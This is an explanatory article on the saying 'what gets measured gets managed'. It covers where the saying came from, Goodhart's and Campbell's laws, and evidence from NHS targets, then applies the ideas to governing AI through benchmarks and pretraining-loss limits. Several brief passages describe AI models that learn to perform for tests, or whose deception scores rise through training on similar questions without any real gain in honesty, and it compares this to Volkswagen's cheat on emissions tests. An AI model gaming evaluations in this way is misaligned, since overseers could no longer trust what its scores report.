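# "What gets measured gets managed" and the governance of AI by metrics

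## Who said "what gets measured gets managed", and what does it claim?

"What gets measured gets managed" is a saying about what happens when people put numbers on work. Most people who quote it credit the management writer Peter Drucker (1909–2005), though no one has shown where he said it. In AI policy, some use it to call for more measurement. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, argue that immature methods of measuring and testing AI stood in the way of the Biden administration's priorities for buying it. Others take the same idea as a warning that people who govern by scores will neglect whatever the scores leave out. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that oversight of AI already rests largely on tests that models have learned to perform for.

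A measure, or metric, is a number that stands for how much of something there is or how well someone does something. Many measures are proxies, which people use in place of something harder to observe. In the foreword to Austin (1996), *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, the software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister give the example of a firm that wants long-term profitability but tracks productivity, which seems close to the goal and is simple enough to measure. A target is a value of a measure that someone is rewarded for reaching or penalized for missing. In AI, the most familiar measures come from benchmarks. Knowledge4Policy's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a European Commission page, defines benchmarking in general as comparison with a standard or reference point. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.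 For example, a model's score of 80% on a set of legal exam questions is a measure. It is a proxy if a law firm reads it as a sign of how the model will handle real cases, and 85% is a target if the developer earns a bonus for reaching it.

### The wording and its dates

The remark that writers most often name as a forerunner comes from a lecture on electrical units that the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave to the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on 3 May 1883. According to Today in Science History, he said that when you cannot express a thing in numbers, your knowledge of it is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Kelvin was talking about knowledge, not management, but Austin observes that advocates of measurement in organisations have taken the remark to heart. The quotation site WIST lists "what gets measured, gets managed" under Drucker as often cited but unsourced,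 with a pointer to Kelvin for comparison.

The management sayings appear in print about a century later, in three wordings. Popik's *What gets measured gets managed* collects printed uses, and the earliest dated one is "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it". On 22 August 1982 the Eugene Register-Guard, an Oregon newspaper, quoted it from Jim Riggs, an industrial engineering professor who was offering to help local companies measure their productivity. Two more American newspapers printed it in the autumn of 1984, one in a column by Ken Blanchard of "The One-Minute Manager".

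The second wording is "what gets measured gets done". Tom Peters used it as the title of a newspaper column with a 1986 copyright, in which he already called it an "old saw". It had been in print since at least 1982, when Peters and Robert Waterman quoted it in *In Search of Excellence* and credited it to the psychologist Mason Haire. Peters thought it was the soundest management advice available and applied it liberally. He told managers to measure customer satisfaction monthly and tie pay to it, hold at least ten small celebrations a month, and spend no more than 35% of their time in the office.

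"What gets measured gets managed" is the youngest of the three sayings on this evidence. The first dated use in Popik's collection is from Fortune magazine of 24 June 1996, which gives it as a favourite saying of a young executive named Brenneman. Four years later, *The false promise of "what gets measured gets managed"* (Emiliani, 2000) called it a widely used catchphrase. It looks like a blend of the two older sayings, but that is a guess.

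### How the credit went astray

The Drucker Institute, which looks after Drucker's legacy, has denied that he said "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it". The neuroeconomist Paul Zak makes the denial in *Measurement Myopia*, which he wrote for the institute in 2013 after one of its staff corrected him about a favourite line. The institute's *The Drucker Quote Library* also marks the sentence as not Drucker's. People usually take the denial to cover "what gets measured gets managed" as well, but neither page mentions that line. Chief Executive's *What Gets Measured Gets Prioritized* is among the later pieces that stretch the denial in this way. It also reports that some people credit Kelvin or even the sixteenth-century mathematician Rheticus, and concludes that the origin is unknown. People have quoted "gets managed" for decades and no one has produced a source, which is good evidence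 that Drucker didn't say it, though weaker than an official denial.

A newspaper column added to the confusion. On 10 February 2008, Simon Caulkin, management editor of the Observer, wrote in *The rule is simple* that someone should have throttled the platitude at birth. Caulkin (2008) considered the saying misunderstood rather than false, and gave what the column called "the full proposition", that measured things get managed "even when it's pointless to measure and manage it", and even when doing so harms the organisation's purpose. The wording was Caulkin's own, but a few lines later the column named V. F. Ridgway, an academic who had written about the side effects of performance measures in 1956.

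Readers mistook the long version of the saying for the original quotation. Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type attributed it to Drucker. When a reader asked for the source, Carr supposed it came from a speech or conversation, since it did not seem to be in Drucker's writings. Johnson, in *Beyond measure*, likewise told business readers that the short saying was shortened from Drucker's sentence. Others credited Ridgway. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* proposes that the idea probably began with Ridgway's paper and lost its warning in "a long game of telephone", while the anonymous quotation page sayingsnquotes credits the short phrase itself to the paper.

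The dates are evidence against the telephone story, because Fortune printed the short version twelve years before Caulkin wrote the long one. The phrase does not appear in the fullest published summary of Ridgway's paper or in the passages that later writers quote from it. Only checking all eight pages of the original would settle whether it appears there.

The nearest thing to the slogan in Drucker's writing is a passage quoted by Maciariello in *Joe's Journal*, where Drucker writes that what we measure, and how, will "determine what will be considered relevant", and through that what people do. In an extract in *The Daily Drucker*, he explains that measurement in a business is never neutral, because choosing to measure something signals to everyone that it matters. He called the balance between the measurable and the nonmeasurable a constant problem of management, and did not conclude that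 managers should stick to what they can count. In *Controls for Nonmeasurable Events*, he gives the example of a company that cannot attract or keep able people. Any experienced executive knows that this matters more than last year's profit statement, yet no one can quantify it, and the measurable results will take a decade to appear.

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry, is misquoted in a way that reverses his meaning. In a single sentence, Deming wrote that people are mistaken to think they can't manage what they can't measure, and called the idea "a costly myth". Hunter points out in *Myth* that people drop the beginning and end of the sentence and credit Deming with the middle. Hunter guesses that the error persists because Deming did press managers to use data. But Deming also listed running a company on visible figures alone among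 the deadly diseases of management. Crediting the statistician Lloyd Nelson, he held that the most important figures are "unknown or unknowable" and that managers must take account of them anyway. One of his examples, reproduced on Popik's page, is a firm that spends $20,000 to train ten people in a skill. The firm will never learn what the training was worth, but pays for it on the theory that it will help.

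### Ridgway's argument

Ridgway's paper, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", appeared in the second issue of Administrative Science Quarterly. Others had already raised similar doubts. Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of measuring city services in 1938. They found numerical measures mostly inappropriate, according to *Holding Accountability to Account*, because such services have several purposes and someone has to judge how much weight each deserves. According to psychsafety.com's page on *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway reports that by 1940 Soviet researchers had decided that one number could not capture how well a firm was doing. Ridgway added to this by going through the possible remedies in order and finding problems with each. Ridgway thought quantitative measures were useful but objected to relying on them without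 knowing their effects.

The first examples involve single measures. In the summary by the accounting scholar James Martin, a public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held quick interviews and placed few applicants in jobs. A law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked fast, easy cases while urgent and difficult ones waited. Factory managers with a production quota chose orders in much the same way, and managers trying to set monthly production records put off repairs and maintenance. In each case the measure motivated people, but they worked harder only at the part of the job that was counted and neglected the rest.

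The obvious fix is to measure more things. Ridgway's example was Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*, which named eight areas for a business to watch: market standing, innovation, productivity, physical and financial resources, profitability, the performance and development of managers, the performance and attitude of workers, and public responsibility. Drucker wanted a "balanced stress" on all eight. Ridgway replied that a list of areas doesn't settle how to balance them. If a manager can raise productivity by cutting back on innovation, the two measures don't show whether the business would gain. The manager still has to make the judgement that the measures were supposed to replace, and has to make it under pressure. The manager can also relieve the pressure on one measure by easing off on another.

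A composite measure deals with this by fixing the weights in advance. With two measures, x and y, the score is ax + by, where a and b are the weights. If a is twice b, a gain of one point in x makes up for a loss of two points in y, and neglecting one measure to improve the other raises the score only if the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. In the first of Ridgway's two cases, the American Institute of Management ranked companies' managements by a composite score. Ridgway recorded no harm from it, but the institute was an outsider with no authority over the firms. In the second, the US Air Force used a composite measure on its own crews, and Martin's summary lists tension, conflicts of role and values, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Unlike in the employment office, the weights may have directed effort as intended, but the pressure to score well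 damaged relations among the crews. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence about composite measures in general.

Ridgway's most quoted point is about measures that carry no reward. Even when managers collect a number purely for information, Ridgway wrote, people will probably read it as one of the "definitions of the important aspects of that job". Austin explains why this is so hard to prevent. Austin separates motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, from informational measurement, which is meant to record their behaviour without changing it. The two differ only in how the measurement is used. A manager can use a figure for how many weeks a software project is behind schedule to decide when to add staff, how to improve the process, or whose pay to raise, and nothing in the figure shows which. The managers who set up a measurement system cannot guarantee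 how their successors will use it, and the staff know that. Unless the staff have unusual trust in management, they prepare to be judged by the number.

Austin makes the same point in criticizing a popular comparison of management measures to cockpit dials. Austin suggests the comparison would be fairer if gremlins worked the wing flaps and fuel flow and also controlled the readings because they feared the pilot might replace them.

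### Four claims in one saying

People who repeat the saying may mean any of four things by it:

1. People attend to what someone measures.
2. What someone measures improves.
3. People neglect what no one measures.
4. No one can manage what no one can measure.

Of these claims, Drucker and Ridgway support the one about attention, but it is only a tendency, since an office can be full of reports that nobody reads. Emiliani used formal logic to argue that the saying is false, and added that it leads firms to manage measurements of no value to their customers. Chief Executive's proposed rewording, "what gets measured gets prioritized", roughly keeps the claim about attention and has the merit of not implying that the result will be good.

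Attention to a measure does not guarantee improvement, because people may attend to the number rather than to what it stands for. The employment interviewers concentrated on their interview count and found few people jobs. Caulkin describes call centres that record the length and cost of every call. They can report high productivity while mostly handling complaints about bad service, and a contractor paid per call has no incentive to improve the service, since that would reduce the number of calls. To conclude that attention leads to improvement, one must also assume that the measure still tracks what it stands for when people try to raise it, and that those people have the means to change what is being measured.

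The saying also doesn't imply that unmeasured things are neglected, just as "watered plants grow" doesn't imply that unwatered ones don't. That conclusion needs the further premise that attention is scarce, so that attention to what is measured is taken away from unmeasured goods, which are things that matter to an activity's purpose but that no measure in use records. The premise is often true. It fits the factories that skipped their maintenance, and Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of teachers who drop what the test does not cover. But managers can resist this pressure. Mintzberg, a management scholar and long-standing critic of managing by numbers, advises them to measure what they can, take seriously what they can't, "and manage both thoughtfully".

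The claim that "you can't manage what you can't measure" is further off still, because it reverses the saying. It makes measurement necessary for management, whereas "what gets measured gets managed" makes it sufficient. Even if people neglected what they couldn't measure, that wouldn't show they couldn't manage it, because people neglect plenty of things they could manage. Yet this version has the most respectable backing. Robert Kaplan and Michael Porter opened a 2011 Harvard Business Review article on the cost of health care by calling it a "well-known axiom". Mintzberg (2016), in *Analyst*, answered that companies manage culture, leadership and the potential of truly new products, though no one has successfully measured any of them. He also asked whether Kaplan and Porter had measured the effectiveness of their own recommendations.

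Several readers defended the axiom in the comments under Hunter's article. They said that managers always have some information, and that interviews, experience and impressions are data too. If all of that counts as measurement, the axiom holds, but only because "measure" now covers any way of finding something out, so the axiom no longer gives anyone a reason to ask for numbers.

The more modest claim that some things are easier to manage once someone has measured them still holds, and much of the argument for measuring AI depends only on that. Burtell and Toner call the immaturity of AI measurement a roadblock, which is weaker than saying that AI can't be managed until it is measured. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argues in a 2026 issue of the newsletter Import AI that measuring a property of an AI system makes it visible to people outside the laboratory, who can then build the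 measurement into the rules.

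## Does measuring something get it managed, and at what cost?

The most direct test of the saying did not support it. Catasús, Ersson and colleagues (2007), in *What gets measured gets … on indicating, mobilizing and acting*, surveyed 109 managers from 41 organisations to see whether having an indicator for something goes with acting on it. They found no significant relationship. Their statistical model fitted the answers better once they added "mobilizing", roughly the talk and effort that rally an organisation behind an issue. They proposed rewording the saying as "What gets mobilized gets managed, especially if it gets measured". A survey of this size could miss a modest effect, and what managers report is not always what they do. But the result is consistent with the idea that measurement helps only people who already want to act.

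The saying does better where money or jobs depend on the number. Much of the best evidence on that comes from English hospitals.

### Waiting times and heart attacks

In 1991 the British government set up an "internal market" in the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Health authorities began to buy care from hospitals, which competed for their contracts. The buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of care. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used the death rate of patients admitted with heart attacks to measure that quality.

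Propper and colleagues compared hospitals that had many rivals within a 30-minute drive with hospitals that had few. They also used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it after that. If competition mattered, the gap between the two groups should have widened and narrowed with the policy. They found that competition shortened waiting times and raised heart-attack death rates. According to the working-paper version, *Competition and Quality* (2003), the gap in death rates was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, more deaths were linked to competition than advances in medical technology prevented.

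Simon Caulkin's 2008 column used this study to illustrate the saying, writing that heart-attack deaths "were not tracked and therefore not managed" (quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist). That is slightly too strong, because hospitals did record the deaths, or no one could have counted them later, but the buyers weren't looking at them. The pressure to improve also came from competition for contracts, and measurement only directed it towards waiting times. The study is therefore evidence about what happens to unmeasured outcomes when people must improve measured ones. It doesn't show that measuring waiting times would have done harm without that pressure.

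Heart-attack deaths are themselves a proxy for hospital quality. Researchers like them because they are fairly common and hard to hide. But heart-attack patients arrive as emergencies, and a hospital could let emergency care get worse while improving the planned operations it competes for. Propper and colleagues accepted that overall quality might have risen in this way. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*, reports a correlation between heart-attack mortality and overall hospital mortality of 0.33 in one English study and about 0.2 in another. Even at 0.33, one accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other.

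Studies of a later reform used the same proxy and got the opposite result. In 2006 the government gave patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. By then it also fixed the price of each procedure, so that hospitals could compete only on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared trends in more and less competitive areas before and after the change. Where competition was one standard deviation above the average, heart-attack mortality fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster, from a base of 13.82%. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals and found fewer deaths and shorter stays in competitive areas, at the same cost.

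Carol Propper, who studied both periods, explains the difference in Research in Public Policy (2010). When buyers can bargain over price but can't easily see quality, hospitals cut costs and quality falls. Fixed prices remove that incentive. This is plausible, but the government also began publishing more information on quality, including death rates, and NHS spending was rising fast, so it is hard to say which change was responsible. Mordoh adds that no one has shown how competition for planned operations would improve emergency care. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, call the recent findings "intensely controversial". The timing is also a problem, since hospitals with many rivals had done worse on heart-attack deaths, but the gap had begun to narrow before the 2006 reform.

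Waiting-time targets are a closer test of the saying, because the government attached penalties directly to a measure. From 2001 it published star ratings for English hospitals, based heavily on waiting times, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Scotland had no such system. Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues compared the two countries in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010) and found that the targets shortened waits in England without any apparent loss in other aspects of care.

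That is an average, and some hospitals harmed patients. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the BMJ, reports an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some of the reported gains were also doubtful. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, repeat figures on emergency departments in which official data had 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. However, auditors who checked the data of 55 hospital trusts concluded that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends.

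### Why effort moves

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding a measured task can hurt an unmeasured one. In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. On a flat salary, the worker would do a reasonable amount of both. If the employer offers a bonus for measured output, the worker does more of the first task and, when the two compete for the same time and energy, less of the second.

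Suppose each extra unit of effort on the measured task displaces k units of effort on the other. The bonus per unit that is best for the employer is then

bonus = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. N is zero or more and grows with the random error in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If the two are equal, the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a flat salary, however accurate the measure is. Holmström and Milgrom applied this to proposals to pay teachers by test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

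An invented example shows how large the loss can get. A worker with 100 hours spends m of them on measured work and u on unmeasured work. The true value of the work is 10√m + 10√u, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The score counts only 10√m. In the last row of the table, the worker can also spend hours gaming the score, each of which adds one point to the score and nothing to the true value.

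| Plan | Measured work (hours) | Unmeasured work (hours) | Gaming (hours) | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 0 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Leaning towards the score | 81 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 133.6 |
| Measured work only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Best score with gaming | 25 | 0 | 75 | 125 | 50 |

The worker doesn't cheat in any of the first three rows, and the score is accurate for the part of the work it measures. Moving ten hours from the even split to measured work adds 6.7 points to the score and lowers value by only 0.7. Moving the last nineteen hours, from 81 to 100, adds ten points and lowers value by 33.6.

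The result also depends on how the worker divided the hours to begin with. A worker who began with only 19 hours on measured work and 81 on the rest could move to an even split and raise the score from 43.6 to 70.7 and the value from 133.6 to 141.4. English waiting times may have been a similar case, since long waits had been a problem for decades and there was probably a lot to gain from giving them more attention. Extra money would also have helped, because a worker who gets more hours can raise the score without taking time from anything else.

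Gaming makes the result much worse. Measured work adds more than a point an hour for the first 25 hours and less after that, so the worker scores highest by doing 25 hours of measured work and gaming for 75. That plan has the highest score in the table but produces the least value.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People often cite Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as if they were interchangeable with each other or with the saying "what gets measured gets managed." The example helps show how they differ. The saying, read as a claim about attention, describes the increase from 50 to 81 hours of measured work.

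Under Goodhart's law, the link between the score and the value breaks down when the score is used to control the work. Suppose workers put in different numbers of hours but always split them evenly. An observer would find that the value is exactly twice the score for every worker, so the score would look like a perfect guide. Once the employer starts to reward the score, the value falls to the same number as the score when workers do only measured work, and to 0.4 times the score when they game.

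Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law now named after him in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a regularity someone has observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Thomas and Uminsky recount that central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, which didn't require anyone to falsify anything.

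The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. He wrote that the more people rely on a numerical social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the very activities it was meant to track. Campbell's examples include a crackdown on crime under President Nixon, in which police recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories, and an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to particular test questions. Both the indicator and the activity are corrupted in the last row of the table, where 75 of the 125 points reflect no work and the worker has given up three quarters of the time that used to go into real work. In a real case, managers at the American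 bank Wells Fargo pressed staff to sell more products to each customer, as a sign of lasting relationships, and Thomas and Uminsky report that the result was 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was building on a formulation by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it drops his "tend to" and so turns a tendency into a rule without exceptions. The waiting-time targets are at least a partial exception, since the official figures exaggerated some gains but still recorded a real fall.

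A measure can also stop being useful without anyone being worse off. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes several ways in which indicators "run down". In one, everybody improves, so the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad. In another, people learn what the indicator leaves out and exploit it. The NHS promised that no one would wait more than two years for an operation, but it counted the wait from the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed consultations. Reported waits fell while real waits stayed the same. A measure can also make performance look worse than it is. The share of crimes that Dutch police solved was falling even as they arrested and prosecuted more people, because the pattern of crime had changed. Someone who knows only that a measure has stopped working cannot tell which of these has happened.

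### When pushing on a proxy still helps

Pressure on a proxy may still do good even when it weakens the link between the proxy and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) make this precise in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They represent pressure on the metric by keeping only the cases where M is above some threshold m and raising m, much as a university might admit only applicants above a certain mark and raise that mark every year.

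They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- **No Goodhart effect.** The average goal among the remaining cases rises to its maximum, and the metric still tells better cases from worse ones.
- **Benign.** The goal still rises to its maximum, but among the remaining cases the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero.
- **Weak.** The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, so further pressure eventually stops helping.
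- **Strong.** The average goal falls to its minimum.

Which of these happens depends largely on how common extreme values are. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy does, the effect is benign. For a high threshold m, the average goal is close to m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is their covariance, a measure of how much they move together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average goal rises by about 0.8 for every point added to the threshold. In this case the university would keep getting better students as it raised the threshold, although the marks would become less and less useful for identifying the best of those it admitted.

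Things go wrong when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so. If the goal has no such tail, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous discrepancy. The effect is weak if the goal and the discrepancy are independent, as earlier researchers had assumed. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where the effect is strong because large discrepancies tend to go with low values of the goal. In this case, the average value of the goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, it shrinks faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer, because a very large discrepancy then has to come with an even lower value of the goal.

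The gaming in the 100-hour example resembles the strong case, since every hour of gaming is taken from real work. But the comparison is loose, because the model describes selection among cases that already exist, whereas workers and hospitals change what they do in response to a target. The results also describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, and most managers stop well before that. They are hard to apply in practice because someone who sees only the metric doesn't know how the discrepancy behaves, and would have to check the goal in some other way, at least occasionally, to find out.

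### Metric fixation

The historian Jerry Muller gave the best-known general account of these failures in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He criticises "metric fixation", which combines three beliefs. The first is that numerical indicators of comparative performance can and should replace professional judgement. The second is that publishing the indicators makes institutions accountable. The third is that the best way to motivate people is to attach financial or reputational rewards and penalties to their measured performance.

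The book's cases come from schools, universities, medicine, policing, the armed forces, business and charity. In an article making the same argument, Muller describes police officers who record serious crimes as minor ones when promotion depends on the crime rate, and surgeons who refuse difficult patients because failed operations would worsen their published results. Even without gaming, staff spend time compiling and reading figures, and organisations become reluctant to try things that may fail. Muller points out that the intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden worked for years, and that their measured productivity would have been zero at any point before they succeeded.

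Muller still sees a use for metrics. The book's favourable examples include intensive-care units in Michigan that cut catheter infections sharply after staff tracked them and used the figures to improve their own work. Muller thinks metrics are most useful in conditions like these, where the people being measured help to design the measures and accept their purpose, and where managers use the results to find problems and not to set pay. Rewards tied to output can also work for repetitive jobs that people do mainly for the money. Muller advises managers to ask what a measure will cost to collect, and whether they need it, before adding it.

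This is sensible advice, but the case for it has gaps. A collection of failures can't show how often metrics fail, and Muller seldom compares metrics with what unaided judgement would have done in the same place. Muller also suggests that the culture of metrics may have contributed to economic stagnation, but offers no evidence beyond weak productivity growth. The English waiting-time targets are again the hardest case for the argument. Ministers imposed them, published the results and threatened managers' jobs, which is nearly everything Muller warns against. Some hospitals gamed the targets and some patients were harmed, but waiting times fell after long waits had persisted for decades under professional judgement.

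## What is the case for governing AI by measurement?

English ministers could set targets for waiting times because hospitals already recorded them and everyone agreed that shorter waits were better. People who want more measurement of AI say governments have few measures like this to work with. Burtell and Toner begin with MiDAS, a government AI system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes.

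Burtell and Toner compare AI with drinking water. Everyone agrees that water should be safe, but a regulator can't enforce "safe" without knowing what might contaminate the water, how to test for it, and what result is acceptable. Researchers and engineers took decades to work this out. The US Environmental Protection Agency now keeps a long list of contaminants, each with detection methods and an acceptable concentration.

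In 2024, government buyers of AI had no such list. Researchers could show that a self-driving car trained in fair weather might fail in rain, but they couldn't reliably fix it. They had many ways to detect and reduce bias but no agreement on which to use. They had almost no way to measure how well chatbots persuade people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, had described "trustworthy" AI with at least eleven adjectives and linked to dozens of tools, without saying which to use or what result would pass. Funding was also short. Senators had proposed $10 million for NIST's new AI Safety Institute, while its British counterpart expected about $125 million a year.

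Burtell and Toner concede that "AI is not water" and that no single set of tests would suit both a system that processes housing applications and one that spots wildlife in photographs. They want standard methods so that each agency doesn't have to invent its own. But the MiDAS case suggests that missing methods are only part of the problem. Michigan could have discovered the false accusations without any new science, by having staff check a sample of cases by hand. That would still have required officials who wanted to know, much as Catasús and colleagues' survey of managers would suggest.

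*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments do much of the measuring themselves. One of its examples was Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial computer vision systems worked less well for people of some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, so that companies would fix problems to avoid bad publicity or regulation. They also wanted governments to track AI research for early signs of new capabilities.

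They made three predictions about what would happen otherwise. First, companies would deploy AI that harmed others, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Second, governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew, and would make hurried laws after unpleasant surprises. Third, the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that served its own interests.

The last prediction has held up fairly well. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from AI companies. Clark's employer, Anthropic, is one of them. But the 2021 proposal would also have left a gap. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have more access to companies' systems than an ordinary customer, and by late 2026 customers could not use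 the strongest models.

### What carbon dioxide, methane and cars have to do with AI

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a broader case in a February 2026 essay, which Clark endorsed in Import AI. Steinhardt argues that measurement can guide strategy, change incentives and make rules enforceable, and gives a precedent for each.

Climate policy is the precedent for using measurement to guide strategy. It was built on the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, together with temperature records. For AI, Steinhardt points to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and to Epoch AI's estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Figures like these help governments judge how soon models will reach a given threshold.

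Steinhardt uses methane as an example of how measurement can change incentives. Satellites can now trace leaks to particular oil and gas sites, and operators repair major leaks within days of detection. AI companies already compete to top public leaderboards. Steinhardt would like public scores for deception and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so that companies compete on those too.

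Fuel economy is an example of how measurement makes enforcement possible. Regulators could set standards for cars once they had the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of the road and gives repeatable results. The European Union's AI Act requires the most advanced developers to test their models with standardised methods, and California has similar expectations. But while developers largely choose how to measure their own systems, regulators can't easily compare the results or enforce the rule. Steinhardt also wants cheaper tests, and ways for auditors to check a model without seeing a company's secrets.

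These precedents differ in how easily someone can change the number without changing the thing that matters. Carbon dioxide itself causes warming, and measuring it doesn't change how the atmosphere behaves. Methane is also directly harmful, and though an operator might try to hide a leak, fixing it is a sure way to remove it from the satellite images. A fuel-economy figure is only a proxy for how much fuel a car will use on the road, and the manufacturer controls the car. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests on rollers and run cleanly only during them.

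An AI score is much more like the car test than like the carbon dioxide record. A bad score on a deception test doesn't itself hurt anyone, and a developer can improve it by training the model on similar questions without making the model more honest elsewhere. This matters much more when governments use the score to enforce a rule than when they use it only to follow a trend, because enforcement gives companies a reason to change the score.

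Steinhardt also writes that people cannot regulate what they cannot measure, and Clark calls measurement "a basic prerequisite" for most forms of AI governance. Both claims are versions of "you can't manage what you can't measure," which is no truer of governments than of managers. A government can protect whistleblowers or make companies report accidents without using a metric.

### A limit on pretraining loss

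The AI measure that most resembles carbon dioxide is probably training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input to AI progress that companies can't easily do without. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a limit, a value that triggers a duty or a halt when crossed. But algorithms have improved so quickly that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that were the most capable of their time.

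In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The text consists of n tokens (words or pieces of words), and each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every next token would score zero.

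OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model about 48%.

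In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. To prepare, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a milestone they must reach before anyone crosses it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. After reaching the milestone, developers could continue to the next limit.

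Such a limit could apply very soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer with a loss of 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, rather than the almost year and a half it would take at the older rate.

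Loss has advantages for this purpose. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike many benchmarks, hasn't hit a ceiling. It might also give warning of abilities no one has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Cotra, who works at METR, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

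Loss has no known equivalent of the water regulator's safe concentration. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Regulators can use health research to estimate roughly how much lead is dangerous, but developers have no comparable evidence that a loss of 0.70 is dangerous and 0.72 is not. They could therefore use a limit on loss to gain time, but they would have to choose the value largely by judgement.

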